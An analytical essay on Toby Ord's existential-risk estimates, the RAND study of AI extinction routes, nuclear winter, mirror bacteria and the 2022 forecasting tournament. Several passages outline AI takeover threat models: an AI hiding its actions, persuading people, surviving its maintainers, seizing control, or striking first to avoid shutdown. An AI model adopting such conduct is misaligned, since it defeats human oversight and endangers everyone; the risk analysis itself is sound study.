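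Ord explained his AI figure as the product of two guesses. He gives about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future. Multiplying the remaining 20% by 50% gives the 10% in the table.

The reasoning behind the 20% is that humans, rather than orangutans, control the planet's future because of human intelligence and the ability to communicate and work together. Something that surpassed us in these abilities could take control instead. This explains why the danger is worth taking seriously, but not why the chance is 20% rather than 2% or 60%.

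Splitting the estimate lets a reader change one part of it. Someone who is certain that such an AI will arrive, but accepts the 20% chance of the transition going badly, would put the AI risk at 20% and the total at about 26%. Someone who accepts the 50% but thinks the transition has only a 2% chance of going badly would put the AI risk at 1% and the total at about 8%.

The bad outcome in this calculation is losing control of the future, which includes disempowerment without any deaths, so the calculation doesn't show how likely Ord thinks it is that AI kills everyone. It is also unclear which AI disasters the 10% covers. The book focuses on a system that seizes control, but it also mentions people gradually handing over power to AI and the deliberate misuse of very capable systems.

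### What remains without AI

Suppose that AI and all the other causes are independent, so that the danger from one tells us nothing about the danger from the others. To avoid every catastrophe, humanity has to avoid an AI catastrophe and also avoid all the rest. Its chance of avoiding the rest is therefore the overall chance of safety divided by the chance of safety from AI:

$$1 - \frac{5/6}{9/10} \approx 7.4\%$$

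Combining the non-AI rows of the table directly gives 8.7% rather than 7.4%, because Ord rounded his numbers. Spread evenly over the century, 7.4% comes to about 0.08% a year, 0.8% over ten years and 2.3% over thirty. The annual figure is close to the 0.1% that Stern's team assumed, but Ord's covers more than extinction, so his chance of extinction alone must be lower.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a world that handles AI recklessly may well handle biotechnology recklessly too. In that case the two dangers would overlap more, and the same total would imply more risk from causes other than AI. That risk would be 6.7% if AI and other catastrophes never overlapped, and the full 16.7% if every future with an AI catastrophe would have suffered some other catastrophe anyway.

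Ord thinks the yearly risk was lower just after 2020 than it will be on average over the century. He told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he didn't really think an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic of this severity could happen the following year, though either could well happen within the century.

Ord's non-AI entries add up to about 9 percentage points. Almost all of that comes from engineered pandemics (3.3), unforeseen dangers (3.3) and the mixed group of other human-made dangers (2). Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and all other natural hazards together add about 0.3. These better-studied dangers alone would give a risk of 0.3% a century, or about 1 in 31,000 a year.

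More than half of the remainder thus comes from dangers that Ord either can't name or groups together without separate figures. He includes the ones he can't name because people discovered many of the known threats only in the last hundred years, and he sees no particular sign that the list is nearly complete. Leaving them out would set their risk at zero, which is surely too low, but it is very hard to say why the figure should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300.

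In the caption to the table, Ord warns that any of the estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The non-AI risks would total about 3% a century if every estimate for them were three times too high, and about 25% if every one were three times too low. Errors in the same direction are quite possible, since one person made all the guesses and may be too gloomy or too cheerful throughout.

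### What Ord has said since

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed how four of the risks had changed. He thought climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading well below the worst of the standard scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions depend. Scientists had also become more confident about how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Their likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of more than 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that chance. The new likely range was 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C.

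Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026 with no option to renew it. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. Ord said his original estimate was so low because he knew of no scientific pathway by which a war fought with the arsenals of the time would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. That reason becomes weaker if countries build many more warheads.

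Ord saw some changes that raised the risk from pandemics and others that lowered it. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments spent disappointingly little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. But researchers had produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He was also hopeful about sequencing all the genetic material in waste water, which could reveal an unknown germ before anyone had symptoms. Language models raised the risk, since they could help more people learn to make dangerous germs.

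His view of AI was mixed as well. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents with no information about human values. By 2024 they were language models trained on a vast amount of human writing, so the challenge had become getting them to act on human values. He noted that language models were not inherently agents, though people could probably build agents out of them. Companies have since done so, which makes his point less reassuring than it was. He worried about competition between the largest technology companies but was encouraged by governments' growing interest in AI.

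Ord gave no new numbers in the talk. He said he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had "moved that far". With rounding this coarse, the risk of nuclear war could double from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 without changing the table.

More recently, in the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that nobody has enough evidence to know when AI will start to transform the world. Forethought's edition of the essay cites, as an example of a long forecast, AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord said transformative AI is likely a decade away. He also thought that AI systems improving themselves would be uniquely dangerous, but that self-improvement might not work at all and governments could still agree to ban superintelligence.

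Those dates are hard to reconcile with only a 50% chance of AI surpassing humanity by 2120, unless Ord expects a ban or a very long gap between AI transforming the economy and surpassing humanity. If the chance of AI surpassing humanity by then were 90%, and the chance of that going badly were still 20%, the AI risk would be 18%. But he may have changed his mind about the 20% too, so the 18% only illustrates the effect of changing one input and shouldn't be quoted as his current estimate.

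### Has Ord exaggerated the risks?

*The Precipice* takes its title from the idea that the present is an unusually dangerous period that can't last long, which depends on a high estimate of the risk. At one in six per century, humanity has an even chance of lasting about four centuries, compared with almost seventy centuries at 1%. *Critical review of The Precipice*, a 2020 essay, disputes the high estimate, contending that engineered pandemics and unaligned AI are much less dangerous than Ord claims.

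The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained case of this kind in a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the risks*. The first thirteen parts cover climate change, a well-known report on AI systems that seek power, and biological threats. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) found no step in Ord's discussion of pandemics that leads to 1 in 30.

Thorstad notes that most of Ord's own evidence on natural pandemics is reassuring. Europe recovered from plagues that killed a quarter to a half of the people in the affected regions, and the fossil record suggests that disease rarely wipes out a mammal species. Ord concedes that most of the remaining risk must come from a collapse that humanity never reverses. Thorstad objects that Ord gives no argument for putting this risk at 1 in 10,000, when it could be thousands or millions of times smaller.

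Thorstad argues that the alarming facts Ord describes about engineered pandemics fall far short of supporting Ord's conclusion. Germs do escape from laboratories, but when the US government commissioned a thousand-page report on research that makes germs more dangerous, the worst outcome modelled was 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Ord mentions that the Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists and stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox, but leaves out a leading expert's view that after twenty years the programme still had no biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad denies that it did, and adds that a motive would not show that anyone will have the means.

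The best reply came from Steven Byrnes, in the discussion under Thorstad's post. He argued that Ord's estimate covers a century, and that much of the worry is about what an amateur or an army could do with the biology of, say, 2085. The failures of Soviet scientists in the 1980s are weak evidence about future biology, and direct evidence can't exist yet. Byrnes also objected to Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe. He said the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill more than half of those infected. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the piece, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and that Ord's figure still seemed ad hoc.

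Other readers challenged Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's 1 in 30. One looked at the support for this claim in an earlier part of the series and found two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. Another pointed out that specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from an engineered germ by 2100 at 1%. That is about a third of Ord's figure, but for a narrower event and a shorter period, so the two estimates may not differ much. The specialists were hardly a neutral sample, however, because about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, the movement Ord helped to found.

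Ord would probably accept part of the criticism. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't expect the book's few pages on each risk to compel anyone to adopt his numbers, and that he published them because readers would want to know what he thought. He and Thorstad disagree mainly about where to start when there is little evidence. Thorstad treats a 3% chance of permanent ruin as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, so he starts from a very low number. Ord starts from the thought that people are gaining a new power to do harm and have no record of controlling it. Thorstad has shown that Ord's text doesn't establish a risk of 1 in 30, but that isn't evidence for a much lower figure such as 1 in 3,000.

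Even if 1 in 3,000 were right, the risk without AI would fall only from 8.7% to 5.6% a century. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the unforeseen dangers and the mixed group, which those thirteen posts don't address.

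## Whether nuclear war, pandemics or climate change could kill everyone

Ord's low figures for nuclear war and climate change, and his much higher one for engineered pandemics, all depend partly on whether it is physically possible for any of these dangers to kill every human being. In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to answer this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, so much of what they found also applies to a human attacker.

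### The RAND team's test

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are so adaptable and live in so many places. They tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. A collapse of society didn't count as a refutation, however many people died.

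*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* reaches a different conclusion about each route to extinction, as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports.

| Route | What it would have to achieve | The team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Kill or starve people everywhere with the roughly 12,000 warheads that exist | They found no plausible way to do it |
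| Engineered pathogens | Kill nearly everyone infected, then reach the communities that had cut themselves off | They couldn't rule it out or say how likely it was |
| Deliberate heating | Release enough of a very potent greenhouse gas to leave nowhere habitable | A true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would help |

One good scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, since three people who examine three methods can easily miss a fourth. The team also gave no probabilities, because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

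For non-AI risk, the most useful finding by Vermeer and colleagues is that none of the three routes would plausibly end in extinction unless somebody was aiming for it. An accidental nuclear war or ordinary global warming could be a catastrophe without coming close to killing everyone. They list what an AI would need besides the intent to cause extinction: control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers had died. Human attackers would similarly have to survive their own weapon, then hunt down the remaining survivors without a working economy to supply them.

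The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objected that an advanced AI would not be limited to these three methods. It could also take control first, which requires far fewer deaths. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI could end the species by any means and over any length of time. One reader correctly replied that this changes the RAND team's question, but the objection still limits what their study can show about AI. It does much less to weaken their findings on war, disease and heating as dangers apart from AI.

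### From billions of deaths to the last few thousand people

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of 8 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000, the extinction threshold in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

As the population shrinks, further reductions are also likely to become harder. Most disasters kill the people they reach most easily, so the survivors would be concentrated on remote islands, in polar stations and in other places where the danger was weakest. A death rate measured in large cities may be a poor predictor of theirs.

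### Nuclear war and the food supply

People who argue that nuclear war could end humanity usually point to famine. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model in which burning cities sent sooty smoke into the stratosphere, where it blocked sunlight and chilled much of the Earth for months. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a report by the university's applied physics laboratory, describes the fierce debate this idea of a "nuclear winter" set off, which faded after the Cold War. Research revived in the 2000s as India and Pakistan built up their arsenals.

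The best-known estimate of deaths from famine after a nuclear war comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*. For six possible amounts of soot, they used climate models to estimate the effect on temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed the results into models of crops and fisheries to calculate how many calories each country would have once its food stores ran out. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion. Measures such as wasting less food would help only a little.

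Nearly all of these deaths would come from hunger. Cosmos' *A nuclear war could starve five billion people* reports that the American-Russian war would kill about 360 million people at first and starve some 5 billion more within two years. Around 2.6 billion people would still be alive, about half a million times the tournament's threshold for extinction. In the model, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their populations.

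Scientists disagree about whether a war would put that much soot into the stratosphere. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* summarises the two main positions. Researchers at Rutgers University expect firestorms, which are fires intense enough to create their own winds, to carry soot very high. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory find that firestorms would be highly unlikely to form even where there was plenty to burn, so little soot would rise high enough to matter.

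The US Congress asked the National Academies to assess the evidence on nuclear war's environmental effects. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the Academies' committee found that uncertainty was greatest at the start and end of the causal chain, in how cities would burn and how people and economies would respond. Errors at each stage carry over into the next. The committee recommended running several models on the same scenarios to find out where they differ. It left out radioactive fallout. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided after the report came out.

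The dispute matters a great deal for the number of deaths but much less for extinction. Far fewer people would starve if the Los Alamos group is right, but billions would survive even if the Rutgers group is right that billions would starve. Extinction would therefore take something considerably worse than the Rutgers group has modelled. Vermeer's team argue that today's arsenals couldn't cause it, because even fires in the places with the most fuel would yield less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the same conclusion and complains that people sometimes "carelessly" call nuclear war an existential risk.

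By contrast, *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, an article on the Federation of American Scientists' website, predicts a famine that would kill most humans and large animals, in a mass extinction like the dinosaurs'. But a famine that killed most people could still leave a great many survivors, and the RAND team dispute the comparison with the dinosaurs.

The number of survivors would depend partly on what people could eat. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (events that suddenly dim the sun) explores balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, using foods that could be produced when ordinary crops fail. These plans are largely untested, and *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* calls for pilot field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions. It draws on work by ALLFED, an organisation that studies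 how to feed people after global disasters.

Even a country that could grow enough food might lose the fuel, fertiliser and spare parts it now imports. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, therefore assumes that all of the country's foreign trade stops. A diesel shortage could kill many people who appear safe when only calories are counted, though it is hard to see how it would kill all of them.

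These conclusions hold for today's arsenals of about 12,500 warheads, but they might not have held in the 1980s. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives a total of more than 70,000 warheads for that decade.

### How far a disease can spread and how many it can kill

Natural diseases have come closest to the death rates needed for extinction, but only in some regions. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90% of the Indigenous people of the Americas. Losing the same share of today's world population would mean over 7 billion deaths and leave 800 million people alive. The 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of humanity. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

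A disease has to do two things almost perfectly to end the species. If it infects a share $r$ of a population $N$ and kills a share $l$ of the infected, then

$$\text{survivors} = N(1 - r\,l)$$

A disease that infected all but one person in a thousand and killed everyone it infected would leave 8 million people alive. If it infected 99.99% of humanity and killed 99.99% of those, it would leave 1.6 million. Evidence that a pathogen is very lethal therefore doesn't show that it could cause extinction. As people noticed the deaths, some communities would also cut themselves off, making it harder for the disease to spread.

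Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was nearly 100% lethal, but they saw these isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction. Isolation works less well against a disease that spreads widely before anyone falls ill, since nobody would know to hide. Some people would still happen to be out of reach, and others might be resistant. In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction from an engineered disease extremely low, without ruling it out.

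Forecasters also disagree more about the risk of extinction than about the risk of catastrophe. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) calculates from answers in the 2022 tournament that the specialists estimated a yearly risk of death from biological disasters 20 times as high as the superforecasters did, and a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high.

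### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, a proposed kind of organism, might get past the obstacles that stop ordinary diseases. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues, a large group of leading biologists, called for a halt to work towards creating one.

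Organisms recognise one another's molecules largely by shape, so the group reasoned that the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to consume a mirror bacterium, and that the immune systems of humans, animals and plants might fail to respond to it. It could then spread through the environment while causing lethal infections in many species at once. The group warned of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

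This bacterium is more relevant to extinction than another very deadly virus would be, because it wouldn't need people to pass it on. If it could live in soil and water, people in a community that had shut its borders could still catch it, and they might lose their crops and livestock too.

The evidence consists of predictions from biochemistry. It isn't clear how well a mirror bacterium would grow in the wild, where many nutrients have the wrong form for it, or whether immune systems would fail to detect it. The most direct test would be to build one, which the group opposes. Their warning may have lowered the risk, since many of the people best able to make a mirror bacterium now know why they shouldn't. A reader could reasonably treat mirror bacteria as a serious exception to the claim that diseases leave survivors, even without being able to estimate the risk.

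### Extreme warming

The RAND team didn't think that speeding up ordinary climate change would kill everyone, because people would move as the tropics became uninhabitable, if necessary as far as the poles. This argument is only that some people would survive, and most of the world's population could still die in that scenario.

The remaining worry is about unlikely outcomes far from the central forecast. In a 2019 model by Schneider, Kaul and Pressel, the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level. Losing them adds another 8°C of warming. The modellers stressed that much about this was uncertain. Even if they are right, the coldest regions would warm towards temperatures that people live with elsewhere. The possibility of such warming therefore makes a global catastrophe more likely, but doesn't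 show how the last survivors would die. Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers have done dangerously little to explore the worst cases. If few people have looked for a route to extinction, the lack of a known one is weaker evidence that none exists.

Deliberate heating is different because it could leave people with no refuge. Vermeer writes that industry can already produce greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole planet too hot for people to live on. The RAND team thought this might refute their hypothesis.

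The quantity is also the main reason to doubt that it will happen. The attacker would need chemical production on a vast scale and would have to hide its purpose and effects from international monitoring until stopping it would no longer help. It is hard to think of a government with that capacity and a reason to kill everyone, including its own people. The RAND team identified a method that would be sufficient for extinction, but the probability of its use depends almost entirely on motive and secrecy, which they didn't try to measure.

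### Collapse, combinations and knock-on effects

A disaster that leaves millions alive could still lead to extinction later. The RAND team acknowledge this and argue that a small population in a ruined society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

The human survival record gives a rough idea of how much more vulnerable people would be after a collapse. Our ancestors lived in small, scattered bands for most of their history, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' softer upper bound on their extinction risk was 1 in 87,000 a year. If survivors faced that risk and took 1,000 years to recover, their chance of dying out first would be about 1.1%. If they took 10,000 years, it would be about 11%. Both figures are near the highest the record allows, and using the bound from the longer record of the genus *Homo* would reduce them to about a tenth.

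The survivors might be worse off than those ancestors. They would mostly lack the skills of hunter-gatherers, and might inherit a damaged climate or a disease that was still spreading. They would also have books, seeds and cities full of refined metal. Nobody knows which differences would matter more, because every collapse in history has been regional, with working societies elsewhere. Ord's estimates also count a collapse that never reversed. His 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war would follow, for example, from a 30% chance of a major war, a 10% chance that it brought down civilisation everywhere, and a 3% chance that civilisation never recovered. (These three inputs are invented, but anyone who gives a figure for this route has to hold some such set of beliefs.)

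Disasters might also strike together. The RAND team note that a pathogen wouldn't have to be as close to perfect if a second attack followed it, and they think a capable attacker would probably combine methods. The fossil record offers some support for this concern. The asteroid that ended the dinosaurs hit a world already under stress from enormous volcanic eruptions in India. In the worst mass extinction, about 250 million years ago, the climate warmed while the oceans lost oxygen and became more acidic. But parts of those extinctions unfolded over thousands of years, and the victims, unlike people, couldn't store food or build shelters.

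If two independent dangers each have a 1% chance of striking in a given decade, both will strike in the same decade about once in 10,000 decades. The chance is much higher if one helps to cause the other, and the evidence for such links varies. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. This seems hard to dispute, since a country that has lost its ports and hospitals can't do much about an epidemic. It is much less clear how much climate change raises the risk of a major war, and even less clear how much it raises the risk of a war that nobody survives.

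Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link in such a chain needs its own evidence, because support for one link doesn't carry over to the rest. For indirect routes to extinction, the evidence is good for the early links, where one disaster makes another harder to manage, but very thin for the last ones, where the remaining survivors die. Leaving these routes out would underestimate the risk, though treating every plausible link as likely would greatly overestimate it.

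### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Someone might conclude from all this that the risk of extinction from, say, nuclear war is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number is nearly always too low to believe. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

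$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) \approx 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

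The chance that a paper contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Errors can enter through the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, or the calculation. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives are at stake, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

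Ord and colleagues argue that if a calculated risk is one in a billion and the calculation is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. They agree that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Allowing for such flaws therefore hardly changes a moderate estimate. It might turn 10% into 10.001%, so it doesn't support the high figures that some people give for AI.

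A second argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk falls back to about two in a billion.

The weakest part of the method is the estimate of how likely disaster is if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. Sometimes other evidence limits that estimate. If astronomers had made a mistake in tracking the largest asteroids, the risk from them would roughly return to its long-run average, which Ord puts at about 1 in 1.5 million per century, rather than jump to 1 in 1,000. No such average exists for engineered pathogens or mirror bacteria.

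Nuclear war falls somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the RAND team's reasoning is seriously flawed, and that if it is, an all-out war would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction from an all-out war would then be at least 1 in 2,000, however confident the team is. Xia and colleagues provide a partial second check, because they modelled the famine country by country and still found places that could feed themselves. But both teams rely on the same science of soot and climate, so a mistake there could mislead them both.

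## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk and its later checks

Physical models can show that extinction would be hard to bring about, but someone still has to turn that finding into a probability. Ord did this alone, while other researchers have asked groups of people for estimates, hoping that individual errors would partly cancel out.

### A poll at a conference

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported guesses from people who had chosen to attend a four-day conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Their median guess for human extinction before 2100 was 19%, or about 0.23% a year if the risk is steady. Most respondents were academics, in fields from asteroids to cost-benefit analysis, and few worked on AI.

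They gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things molecule by molecule). They gave all wars together 4%, the largest engineered pandemic 2%, and the largest natural pandemic 0.05%. Twelve years later, Ord included nanotechnology in a mixed group of dangers and gave the whole group 2%. The 2008 figure for nanotechnology may reflect what people in the field were discussing at the time more than any knowledge of such weapons.

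Sandberg and Bostrom didn't claim much for the results, and the 19% is best treated as the result of an informal poll. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give an outcome a higher probability after seeing a list of the ways it could happen.

### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a much more careful exercise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, ran it from June to October. The institute's research director, the economist Ezra Karger, described the project in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, applied for funding in 2021, soon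 after Ord's book and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They had looked for a large, systematic survey of people's views on existential risks and found none.

Karger said the team spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier sources used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction. For the main questions, they used the two thresholds described earlier (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years, and fewer than 5,000 people alive).

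The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants revised their own forecasts and written reasons while working with a team. Each team then summarised its members' arguments. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations and rewarded accuracy, though for the distant questions they needed a basis for rewards that didn't require waiting until 2100.

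### What the two groups predicted

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |

For individual causes, the experts' column gives the median estimate from specialists in that field. The AI figures come from about 30 people. The organisers left pathogen extinction out of the tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. They asked about it in a survey afterwards, so respondents answered without debating the question first.

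The superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%) but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction estimates by their median catastrophe estimates implies that about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes would cause extinction, compared with 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes and 1 in 80 catastrophic engineered pandemics. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that the AI figure is higher because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. This fits the RAND team's finding that none of the routes it studied would plausibly end in extinction unless somebody was trying to cause it.

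The smallest figures need some caution. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens 0.0018% and all other natural causes 0.0043%. Adding their figures for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens brings the sum to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave to extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, because a different person can be in the middle on each question, and the 1% also covers causes the tournament didn't ask about. But the gap is proportionally wider for extinction by 2050, which the superforecasters put at 0.3% from any cause, 0.03% from AI and 0.01% from nuclear war.

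Morris, writing with the institute about its plans for further research, notes that people judge tiny probabilities poorly. They usually treat such probabilities as zero, but give a remote possibility too much weight when asked to think about it. It is unclear whether even good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%.

The forecasts for earlier dates are more relevant to the coming decades. The superforecasters put extinction from any cause at 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. That is roughly 0.001% a year until 2030 and 0.014% a year after that. The AI specialists put extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. The median forecast in both groups was far below 10% for any single decade.

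### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check in time

Nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and a forecaster who correctly predicts survival to 2100 will probably be dead by then. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly.

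For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers scored only the prediction. For example, a participant who believes AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.5%, can report both numbers honestly and is scored on how close 0.5% is to the superforecasters' actual median. The hope is that people who weigh evidence well can also predict what other careful people will conclude from it. Hadshar reports some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they also do so on distant ones.

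People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of the AI specialists, compared with 3% among all the AI specialists. For superforecasters, the corresponding medians were 0.088% and 0.38%. If the scores measure good judgement, this is a reason to favour the low estimates.

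There are other explanations, though. The top fifth of the AI specialists was five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. When most answers are low and a few are very high, the people with high estimates make the least accurate guesses about others, so they would score badly even if they were right about the risk.

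### Four months of argument

Discussion hardly brought the two groups' views closer, although the organisers had expected it to and paid people for persuading others. According to Morris, participants disagreed about human extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

In the teams' summaries, sceptics stressed how hard it would be to reach remote communities, as the RAND team later did, and added that an AI would gain little from the effort of finding them. Others replied that an AI could try many methods and might need to succeed only once, or that it might attack first to stop people from shutting it down.

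Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the stalemate puzzling if people were methodically updating their beliefs as evidence came in, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little risk of soon being shown to be embarrassingly wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

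That pattern can also arise from consistent beliefs. Someone might expect a few uneventful years followed by great danger, for example because they think the danger starts only when AI surpasses people.

Participants' accounts suggest that the format was partly to blame. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week. By the time a reply came, the participant had forgotten the argument and had to rely on notes. Another would have preferred calls to comment threads. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

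Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, complained in an account Alexander quotes at length that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions when a few central ones deserved most of the time. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the obstacle then looked solvable. If most disagreements rested on several such obstacles, four months was probably too short to find them all.

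### Why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree

In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarised a smaller follow-up project that covered only AI. The researchers chose 22 participants who disagreed with one another. The sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. A catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover, which is somewhat broader than the tournament's definition.

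Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team had four possible explanations for the disagreement:

- The two sides hadn't properly engaged with each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen in the next few years.
- They expected different things to happen later.
- They had different views of the world in general, such as how fragile it is and how well governments respond to danger.

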